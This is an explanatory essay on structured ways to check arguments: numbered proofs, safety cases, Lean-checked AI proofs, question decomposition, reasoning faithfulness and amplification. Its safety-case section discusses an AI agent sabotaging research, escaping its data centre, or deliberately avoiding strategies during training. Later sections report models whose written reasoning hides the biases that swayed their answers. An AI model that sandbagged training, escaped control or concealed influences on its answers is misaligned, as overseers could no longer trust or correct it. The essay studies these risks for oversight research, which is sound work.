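The study also doesn't measure whether a map helps someone check an expert's argument. LSAT questions use short passages that need no specialist knowledge, and the essay grader scored how well students understood and presented arguments. A councillor who maps the traffic report may see which claim about the counters matters and still not know whether it is true. The results also don't show how well people notice an error that a skilled author has hidden in a map.

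### Numbered proofs

Mathematical proofs can be hard to check for similar reasons. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport complains that a reader of a prose proof often can't tell whether a sentence states a new fact or justifies an earlier one. Lamport numbers every statement and writes its proof underneath, citing the earlier steps the proof uses. The last step is always "Q.E.D.", which stands for the statement being proved. It needs its own proof, which shows how that statement follows from the earlier steps. If the argument splits into cases, the Q.E.D. step has to show that the cases cover every possibility.

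The format also works for arguments outside mathematics. Here is the bus-lane report as a short piece of prose:

> The counters recorded 20,000 cars a day before the bus lane opened and 18,000 after. They stood in the same places and ran in the same season both times. The lane therefore cut traffic by 10 per cent.

In Lamport's style, it becomes:

*Claim:* The bus lane cut car traffic on the main street by 10 per cent.

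1. The counters recorded 20,000 cars a day before the lane opened and 18,000 after.
   *Proof:* The town's records.
2. The two counts are comparable.
   *Proof:* The maintenance log gives the same places and the same season for both.
3. Traffic fell by 10 per cent.
   *Proof:* By 1 and 2, since 2,000 is 10 per cent of 20,000.
4. Without the lane, traffic would not have changed.
   *Proof:* ???
5. Q.E.D.
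   *Proof:* By 3 and 4.

The prose omits step 4. The writer notices the gap at the last step, when they have to explain why a fall in traffic shows that the lane caused it. Step 3 is not enough to show this, so the writer has to add step 4 and look for a proof of it. If traffic also fell elsewhere in the town, step 4 is probably false.

Lamport's example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. It proves that if a function's slope is positive throughout an interval, the function is increasing there. Spivak takes two points in the interval, a and b, with a < b. By the Mean Value Theorem, the slope somewhere between them equals the average slope, (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a). Since the slope is positive everywhere, f(b) must be greater than f(a).

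When Lamport numbers the steps of Spivak's proof, the first step, "Let a and b be two points in the interval", needs a proof that two such points exist. Lamport can only write "???" there, because the book's definition allows an interval with one point or none. The theorem is true, but Spivak never explains why showing that f(b) > f(a) proves it. Lamport's repaired version begins by stating that, by the definition of an increasing function, it is enough to take any two such points and prove f(b) > f(a). A mathematician would fill this in without thinking, but Spivak was writing for first-year students.

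Lamport recommends looking for further gaps by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every statement. If a step needs a longer answer, the writer gives it numbered substeps (2.1, 2.2 and so on) that end in their own Q.E.D. Readers who are already convinced can skip the lower levels. In the calculus example, asking "Why?" reveals that the proof also relies on an unmentioned earlier theorem, that a function with a slope at every point is continuous.

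Lamport's evidence that the method catches errors comes from his own experience and that of a few colleagues. One mathematician wrote out a structured version of a textbook proof by hand to find a known error, but missed it. He found the error only when he typed up that version for Lamport to read. One referee found Lamport's longest proofs tedious and said they did not separate the routine steps from the surprising ones. Another thought the structured format might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

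### Safety cases

In many industries, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a railway signal or a reactor is safe for a particular use. They rely on evidence because they can't prove safety from axioms. Goal Structuring Notation, one of two common notations for safety cases, was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. It puts claims in boxes called goals and links them through "strategies", which describe how the lower goals support the one above. The lowest goals rest on evidence, and a small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished.

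The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set out how a developer might argue that a very capable AI system is safe. Whenever the author splits a claim into subclaims that do not logically guarantee it, the author must add a "side-claim" explaining why they are enough. The side-claim then needs support like any other claim. The diagram also includes "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence.

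Buhl and colleagues use the example of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The developers would train the agent through debate. The top claim of the argument is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and four main claims support it.

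| Main claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good enough debaters can exist; signs that training has levelled off | A way to show that the agent did not avoid winning strategies during training |
| An agent that debates this well gives correct answers most of the time | A proof about the debate rules; trial debates to test human judges | Any evidence that small errors along the way leave the final answer unchanged |
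| The agent's error rate stays low in use | Continued training on its real work | Evidence that the developers have set this training up correctly |
| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Expert analysis of how the agent could sabotage research, and a calculation of how many bad actions it could take | Full arguments about malicious code and about the agent escaping from the data centre |

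Two of the boxes for evidence are empty. One is for the claim in the first row that the main danger in training is an agent that deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this claim mostly a hunch. The other is for stability, the property described in the second row's claim about small errors. Much of the evidence in the remaining boxes is hypothetical, because the sketch describes what a developer would need to provide. Buhl and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to rule out deliberate avoidance reliably, and they conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

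The side-claims deserve as much attention as the empty boxes. One is that the case covers every way the agent could do harm, and another is that there are no further reasons why the debates might lead to false answers. These claims serve the same purpose as the "all other problems" branch in the fault-tree experiments, where even experienced mechanics failed to notice large omissions. Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting them with expert analysis and deliberate attempts to find faults, but both methods depend on someone thinking of the missing item.

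An argument can fail even though every part looks acceptable. For example, its author might use the same term in different senses in different subclaims. If human judges see only the claims at the bottom of the tree, each one may look true, and nobody will notice that the claims together don't support the conclusion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The AI versions mostly try to justify a finished system, which makes it more tempting to choose a structure that fits the evidence already available. A neat diagram can make such a case look stronger than it is.

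### Proofs that a computer checks

In all these layouts, a person still has to judge each step. In mathematics, a computer can check every step against fixed rules of logic. In *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)*, Lamport described his numbered proofs as a middle ground between ordinary prose, which is easy to write but full of errors, and mechanical checkers, which made even correct theorems very hard to prove. In 2011 he thought it would be decades before writing a machine-checked proof was as easy as writing a careful informal one. AI systems now do much of the work of writing machine-checked proofs.

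Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and axioms. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many operations are needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The usual method takes about n³ operations, and by 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. According to the proof, the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper and the accompanying Lean proof.

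The Lean proof is far too long for most people to read. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside rebuild of nearly 258,000 lines. Two separate checking programs accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People can instead concentrate on a short "challenge file", which contains the theorem and the definitions it needs. According to Maier, the file defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate that such programs can approach. A tool called Comparator then compares the challenge file with the proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package registry, Comparator guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement as the challenge file, uses only the permitted axioms, and passes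 the kernel.

A reader still has to check that the challenge file states the same result as the paper. Here the two differ slightly. The paper's main theorem also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every size of matrix, and the Lean version covers neither. Maier notes that the missing division hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

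Other mismatches can be serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. A proof can pass the strictest check described there even though someone wrote the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) gives an example. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. This makes the statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false for these numbers, although it looks obviously true. *Lean Atlas* (2026) lists other common faults, such as missing assumptions and replacing the intended goal with a different one.

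AI systems can miss these faults in their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in which three wrongly written statements survived several rounds of an AI agent's self-review. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and suggesting bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples to the statements. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

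A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have assumed the written proof was sound.

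They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the closest version in the Lean code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says minor discrepancies of this kind are no reason to doubt that AI is solving these problems, though he thinks it may take years to understand the solutions. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code proves the theorem. The discrepancy matters mainly to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse the stronger estimate. *FaithSieve* (2026) proposes checking the written argument itself by translating it into Lean one step at a time, and counting a success only when the translation matches the original step.

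Most questions have no such checker, because their terms lack exact definitions and their answers don't follow from agreed axioms. A transit planner would first have to define "better service" precisely, and people could reasonably reject the definition. Other claims, such as where a traffic counter stood last year, depend on observation and can't be established by logic alone. New information can also overturn most everyday inferences, whereas it can't invalidate a valid proof.

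A computer could still check the arithmetic in step 3 of the bus-lane argument and, given suitable definitions, whether the conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4. But step 4 is about what would have happened without the lane, which somebody has to judge from evidence such as traffic counts in the rest of the town.

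## Having language models answer by subquestions

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. Each token depends on the model's context, which is all the text it has received and written so far. The model can split a question into subquestions, answer them and combine the answers without a person's help. The person who sets this up must still decide who writes the subquestions, whether they come all at once or one at a time, and how much text the model can see while it answers each one.

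### Ways to set it up

Suppose the question is whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House was alive when it opened. A person could write three subquestions: who was the architect, when did the architect die, and when did the building open? Or they could show the model a few worked examples about other topics and let it write its own subquestions. This takes less work per question, but the model may leave out an important subquestion.

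The subquestion about the architect's death depends on his name. A model that writes all its subquestions in advance has to leave a blank, as in "When did [answer to question 1] die?" A model that writes them one at a time can write this one after it finds the name, Jørn Utzon, and can change its plan if an answer is unexpected. But when the list is written in advance, someone can check it for gaps before the model starts answering.

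In a shared context, the model answers each subquestion with the original question and all its earlier work available. With isolated contexts, each subquestion goes to a fresh call to the model. Suppose the original question is whether Jørn Utzon was alive when the Sydney Opera House opened. One call receives only "When did Jørn Utzon die?" and returns "2008". Another receives only the question of when the opera house opened and returns "1973". A final call receives the original question and the collected answers, and answers that he was alive. Ought's experiments isolated human participants from each other in much the same way.

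Researchers tried several combinations of these choices in 2022 and 2023. In least-to-most prompting, the model first listed the subquestions from easiest to hardest, then answered them in order with the earlier answers in the prompt. In self-ask, the model wrote one follow-up question at a time and answered it before writing the next, sometimes with help from a search engine. In decomposed prompting, the model sent each subtask to a separate prompt written for that kind of task, or to an ordinary program such as a calculator.

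### An early test on arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group, tested whether splitting questions into subquestions helped GPT-3, a 2020 model that was poor at arithmetic. In one task, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). Given ten worked examples, it either gave the result directly or rewrote the expression one operation at a time. Deeper expressions required more operations in a row. In a second task, each function was defined by two calls to a simpler one, so the number of calls grew exponentially with depth. GPT-3 used separate queries to work out which values it needed and then combine them.

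| Task | Depth | Correct, direct (%) | Correct, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 15.4 | 66.4 |
| | 2 | 4.4 | 39.5 |
| | 3 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| Branching functions | 1 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| | 2 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| | 3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The intermediate results themselves must have contributed to the gain, not just the extra computation that a longer answer gives a model. To test this, EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with blank spaces to the same length, and accuracy fell slightly.

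The share of nested steps containing a mistake rose from 34 per cent at depth 1 to 80 per cent at depth 3. GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression at every step, so deeper expressions required more steps and made each one harder. The branching results may understate how well splitting could work, because the sample prompts contain errors. One example gives 5 as the value of f(5) but then calculates with the correct value, 44. If GPT-3 was given the same text, the examples were teaching it to ignore the answers it received.

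Splitting problems into steps made no difference on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices. GPT-3 got 21 to 22 per cent right with or without worked solutions, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Many steps required a relation such as distance equals speed times time, which the worked solutions often omitted. Listing the steps didn't help because GPT-3 couldn't do them individually.

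### From prompts to sub-agents

Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. These reasoning models often split a problem into parts without special prompting, so the prompts of 2022 and 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. Agent systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code still use the basic idea, since a main model can delegate parts of a job to sub-agents with their own contexts.

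Isolated contexts also let a model work on more text than it can read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's whole input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model is given only the input's length and a short extract. It then writes code to search the input, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece, perhaps thousands of times in a loop. The results go into other variables, so they don't fill the main model's context. The process stops when the code sets a variable for the final answer.

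They tested this with GPT-5, whose sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and with the open model Qwen3-Coder. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can make sub-calls, and at depths 2 and 3 those sub-calls can split their own tasks further. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. OOLONG requires labelling and counting almost every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries.

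| Set-up | GPT-5: CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder: CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 66.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

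Sub-calls helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work divides naturally into many small comparisons. On CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder did best with no sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline at greater depth to syntax errors in its code, since every sub-call that writes code is another chance to make one. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions and OOLONG has 50, so small differences between rows mean little.

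How a problem is split still matters for reasoning models. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent by itself, 50.6 per cent as a recursive model, and 65.6 per cent as a recursive model with hints on how to split the problems. Without the hints, recursion raised the score in chess from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent but lowered it in mathematics from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent and in computer science from 40.4 to 11.0 per cent. The hints raised the recursive model's scores to 32.0 per cent in mathematics and 46.0 per cent in computer science. The comparison doesn't include ordinary GPT-5.2 with the same hints, so some of the gain may not have come from recursion.

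Training can also improve how a model splits its work. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. After training, its performance when working recursively improved by a median of 28 per cent on the test tasks, although the examples came from unrelated tasks.

### Voting on a million steps

The longer a chain of calls, the more likely it is to contain an error, and a single error can ruin the result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the task into tiny steps and using voting to decide each one. The paper tests its system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1,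 or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier tests had found that models working alone became unreliable beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

In each call, the model is given a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step.

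Suppose a single vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any series of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The first series contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore:

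p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of the right answer are 999 to 1 with a single vote and nearly a billion to 1 with a lead of three votes. The chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly is almost zero with single votes, about 35 per cent with a lead of two, and about 99.9 per cent with a lead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

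Voting works much less well when each call makes many moves. If each call made 1,000 moves at 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, only 37 per cent of calls would get every move right. MAKER counts two answers as agreeing only if they match exactly, so it would need many more calls to find a winner. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

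MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error, though one step took 18 rounds of voting. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some moves got two wrong votes in a row more often than independence would predict. To reduce these correlated errors, MAKER discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with around one in a thousand for shorter ones.

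Voting does little to correct errors that all the voters share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with nine workers and an occasional shared failure that changes all their error rates. Suppose each worker is wrong 10 per cent of the time on ordinary cases, but 80 per cent of the time on the 5 per cent of cases where the shared failure occurs. Each worker is then wrong 13.5 per cent of the time overall. If the workers' errors were independent, a majority of the nine would be wrong in about 0.4 per cent of cases. With the shared failure, the majority is wrong in about 5 per cent, because it nearly always gets the cases with the shared failure wrong.

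The Towers of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well, because there is one correct next move and a short description of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the test shows that models can carry out a known split very reliably, but not that they can find one. In an early experiment on multiplying large numbers, models also proposed and voted on the splits, with promising results. Voting is harder for a question like whether anything else could explain a fall in traffic, because two good answers would rarely use the same words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether such answers agree, though its judgement could also be wrong.

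### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A model's written steps are useful to a checker only if the model relied on them. It might reach its answer some other way and write plausible steps to go with it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model got its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, compares three formats. One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

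- **Chain of thought:** The model writes ordinary step-by-step reasoning and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** The model writes a subquestion ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answers it (1996), then does the same for Paramore (2004). All of this happens in one context.
- **Factored decomposition:** The model lists the subquestions, and separate calls answer each one in isolation. The model puts those answers into any later subquestions that need them and repeats the process until it has enough information. A final call answers the original question using all the subquestions and answers.

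They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and gave it 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts about different subjects, and they kept only its yes-or-no questions. StrategyQA requires the model to work out which facts it needs. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. For comparison, the model also answered directly after seeing examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

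| Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues then tested faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model still gave its original answer. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning to reach that answer. In the corruption test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it, then counted how often the final answer changed. They did this at three randomly chosen steps for each piece of reasoning.

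Two further tests introduced a bias. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer while asking what the model thought. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". If a bias lowered the model's accuracy but the written reasoning never mentioned it, the reasoning left out something that affected the answer. The researchers found essentially no mention of the biases in the reasoning they read.

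| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change, user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change, examples always "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Average accuracy change under bias (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

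Writing subquestions accounts for most of the improvement in the corruption test, since the score was already 28.7 when the model answered them in a shared context. Truncation and bias results improved only when the model answered each subquestion in a separate context. When the user suggested a wrong answer, subquestions in a shared context did worse than ordinary reasoning. The small gain when the answer to every example was "A" was probably noise, so the evidence on bias comes almost entirely from the suggestion test.

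### Why isolation helps, and what it costs

If a call contains only "When was the band The Shins formed?", the user's suggested answer can't affect the response unless the subquestion repeats it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer only through the written reasoning. Isolating the subquestions prevents the original prompt from directly influencing their answers. It can still directly influence the final answer, because the model sees the original question again at the last step. This probably explains why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

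Solving subproblems in isolation can also affect what a model learns. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that marks a subproblem in its own output, solves it in a new context and returns only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models of this kind on expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), with each result reduced to its last digit. They trained others on the same calculations with all the earlier steps in view.

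Both kinds of model were almost perfect on new problems of the length they had trained on. On calculations 25 to 50 per cent longer, the isolated models got 99.3 per cent right and the others got 24.5 per cent. At more than five times the training length, the isolated models got 76.4 per cent right and the others 9.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then added a shortcut to the training data by making a value returned by an earlier step always equal the final answer. In the test, the two values differed. Models that could see the earlier steps still gave the earlier value in 92.7 per cent of cases and were right in 7.0 per cent. The isolated models, which couldn't see it, were right in 87.3 per cent. A model that reads everything can also represent the correct rule, but it may learn the shortcut instead because the shortcut is simpler. The experiment supports the explanation, but it used small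 models doing artificial arithmetic, so it doesn't show how faithful a large model's written reasoning is.

In the 2023 study, answering the subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with ordinary chain of thought. On OpenBookQA, this method did worse than answering directly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, then asked them again without fixing them. At other times, the collected answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

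Isolation also makes some errors harder to catch. If the first call names the wrong architect for the opera house, the next call will look up when that person died, without the information needed to detect the mistake. A model working in a shared context might detect that the name doesn't fit the building.

### Reasoning models since 2023

Newer work makes the corruption test harder to interpret. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one step in a correct solution, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the mistake led to a wrong answer. GSM8K contains school math problems, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

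| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (reasoning model) | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed the mistake more often on tasks that were harder for them. The reasoning model followed it less often overall, and seemed more likely to detect and correct it. A model can reach the right answer either by ignoring its written steps or by reading them and fixing the mistake, so a low corruption score doesn't prove that its reasoning is unfaithful. In the 2023 study, all three formats were tested on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap between 9.6 and 33.6. Some of the gap could still arise because mistakes were easier for the model to fix in some formats than in others.

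Reasoning models often mention a bias that changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning 69.7 per cent of the time on average, from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 53.9 per cent when the hint was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had given that answer before. Classifying the same responses by a different method raised the average to 82.6 per cent, so the figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement.

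Young also found keywords related to the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. In systems with sub-agents, a sub-agent usually returns only its final answer, so the main model might receive no sign that a hint had influenced the result. A person could still find out if the developer kept the full record.

None of these studies used a reasoning model to repeat the 2023 comparison of three formats, so it isn't clear whether answering subquestions in isolation still makes reasoning more faithful but somewhat less accurate. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still lists separately answered subproblems among the ways to improve faithfulness. The effect on accuracy now seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found large gains from sub-calls when the input divided into many small comparisons, and large losses on mathematics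 when GPT-5.2 had no hints about how to split the problem. They measured accuracy and cost, not faithfulness. A single sub-call to a reasoning model may also contain thousands of words of reasoning, and isolating that call from the original question doesn't guarantee that its answer follows from that reasoning.

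## Having people check an AI's answer piece by piece

A language model can split a question into parts without anyone looking at them, but oversight requires a person to judge at least some of the parts. Amplification is a training method based on these judgements.

### The amplification loop

Christiano and colleagues train an AI assistant on questions that a person can answer only with the assistant's help. One round has four steps:

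1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. The current assistant answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and this continues for a fixed number of turns.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the assistant to give that final answer directly.

The improved assistant then answers the subquestions in the next round. At first its answers are random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, and the assistant learns to copy those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and the assistant learns to answer the harder questions too. For this to continue, the person and the assistant together must always do better than the assistant alone, though Christiano and colleagues say that a 10 per cent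 improvement would be enough to learn from.

People are too slow to answer every training question, so the developers train a second model to imitate how a person chooses subquestions and combines answers. This model produces most of the training data. The developers have to keep collecting examples from people because the assistant's answers change as it improves.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* considers what would happen if training worked perfectly, using a person called Hannah as an example. The first assistant would answer as Hannah would. The second would answer as Hannah would if she could consult the first, which amounts to consulting copies of herself. The third would answer as Hannah would if those copies could consult further copies. If the rounds never ended, the result would be HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), a person who can consult copies of the same arrangement.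 Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2016 to specify what a person would conclude after thinking about a question as well as possible. Nobody could build HCH, but amplification tries to approximate it.

A trained assistant can't always match HCH. HCH could play perfect chess by having each copy explore one possible next move, until the copies had covered every possible game. An assistant has to answer quickly, without exploring every game, so it can learn only the answers that some shorter method also reaches.

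Training also discards the tree of subquestions. The assistant learns to give the final answer, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may get there in a completely different way from the person who split the question. A commenter on Ought's 2018 talk asked why anyone would write out small steps and then train only on the top question and its answer. Having an expert answer the question directly would be more efficient, but splitting it is useful when no expert could. The assistant's eventual answer still comes without the steps that people approved, and any steps it writes out afterwards may not show how it reached that answer.

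### A test on algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles that have exact answers. A short program took the person's place and split the questions. The table shows how many times training needed to call the program.

| Type of question | Calls to the splitting program |
|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after a shuffle is repeated k times? | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
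| Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | 20,000 |
| How many steps is it from x to y in a network? | 24,000 |
| What do a function's values add up to, over all inputs matching a pattern? | 10,000 |

For example, the program splits the question of where an item lands after 40 shuffles into two subquestions: where it lands after 20, and then where an item starting from that position lands after another 20. The assistant learns to answer for small numbers of shuffles before it can help with larger ones.

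For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the model learned the tasks almost as fast without any correct answers to the full questions, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Errors could have built up because each assistant learns from answers that depend on an earlier assistant's work, but in the shuffling task, accuracy fell only slightly from one level of splitting to the next.

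The experiment shows that the loop can be stable when the splits are perfect. Christiano and colleagues say that it gives no evidence on whether people can split real questions well, because a program wrote the splits.

### Summarising a book from short passages

OpenAI put people into a similar process three years later. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book. At each step the model's input also included as many earlier summaries as would fit, so it could follow the story.

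Labellers, the people who supervised the training, wrote some of the summaries themselves and chose the better of two for others. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a page or two of the book for a passage and a set of shorter summaries at higher levels. Comparing two summaries of a passage took about four minutes, including the reading. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours, and summarizing it took another hour.

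To test this, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the others on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 per cent scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, but were much better on average.

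Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries of individual parts, because errors accumulated as the model combined the part summaries. Labellers complained most often that the model confused the characters and what they had done. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage.

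The training could reward such a mistake at the next level up. A labeller who sees only the summaries can't know that the proposal never happened, and would probably prefer a summary that mentions it to one that leaves it out. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting labellers consult the original text might have helped. They also found that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the higher levels brought no overall improvement, and the researchers couldn't establish why the last model trained that way got worse.

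Summarizing can remove information before anyone can judge it. A detail in a mystery novel may seem trivial until the final chapter, and a growing resentment may show only in small remarks that no chapter summary would include. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues told the model at every level of summarizing which question about the book it was helping to answer. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Knowing the question helped the model decide what to keep, but it had to go through the book again for each one.

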